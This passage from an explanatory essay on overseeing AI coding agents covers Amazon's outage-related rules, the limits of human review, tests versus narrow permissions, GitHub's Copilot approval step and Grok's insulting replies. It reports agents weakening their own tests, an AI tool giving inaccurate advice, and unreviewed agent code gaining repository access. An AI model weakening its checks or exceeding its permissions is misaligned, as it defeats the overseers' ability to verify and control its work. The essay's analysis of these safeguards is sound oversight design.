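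Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements false. It also told a reporter that these engineers don't need such approval (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). The Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting about the outages, and only the earlier one listed AI-assisted changes as a factor (Fortune, 2026). Amazon may have considered the rule and dropped it, but the public evidence doesn't settle this, so the reported rule is weak evidence that large companies require senior approval.

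Amazon does confirm another rule, mandatory peer review for production access, which it introduced after an AWS service interruption involving its coding tool Kiro. Amazon blames the interruption on misconfigured access controls. This rule is easier to enforce because it depends on what someone can access rather than on who wrote the change.

A company can apply a rule for AI-assisted changes only if it knows which changes those are. By Amazon's account, only one of the retail incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The change history would show a human author, even though the mistake began with the tool. A second agent that read the same wiki might well have agreed with the advice.

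Five agents that each make 20 edits a day produce 100 edits. At 15 minutes per edit, one named person responsible for them would need 25 hours a day to review them all. The bank can slow the agents down, which gives up much of their advantage, or accept that the person will sign changes without reading them, which preserves accountability but removes independent judgment.

Holding a person responsible can also be unfair to them. Last Week in AWS criticizes Amazon for working harder to defend the reputation of its AI tools than that of its engineers. A company that blames every incident on human error has less reason to fix the tool. The responsible person therefore needs the authority to reject changes, limit the agent and take it offline.

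### Tests and permissions in place of review

The other response is to rely on stronger tests and narrower permissions instead of the author or a reviewer. This suits agents that write quickly, because a test can run 100 times a day. Limits on what the agent may do protect the bank even when the tests miss something. For example, if the refund tool needs a person's approval to pay more than $10, a bad line in the prompt can't make it pay $500 without that approval.

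Passing tests doesn't show that a change should be made. The line about refunding delivery fees could pass every test and reduce complaints even though the bank never decided to offer such refunds. A finance reviewer would ask who had approved the cost. Without a reviewer, the bank has to anticipate that question and write a test or limit to address it. The bank also has to prevent the agent from weakening its own tests, which was a risk in Warp's and Salesforce's systems.

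Running tests on a change nobody has read can be risky, because the tests execute the agent's code. GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor, so by default automated workflows, including tests, don't run on its changes until a person clicks a button (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, GitHub, 2026). Since March 2026, administrators have been able to remove this step to get results faster, but GitHub warns that unreviewed code could then gain write access to the repository. A team that wants to test without review should therefore run the tests on machines that hold no passwords or keys and can't change the repository.

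Narrow permissions keep the bank from automating some of the work it wanted to, because an agent that can't issue refunds has to pass those customers to a person. They also do little to prevent harmful text. Grok needed no special access to insult people, because its job is to write public replies. After xAI found the cause in July, it tested the repaired bot on simulations of the threads that had triggered the bad replies. It could have run the same tests before the update, but only if someone at xAI had thought to test hostile threads and had treated a change to upstream code as a change to the prompt.
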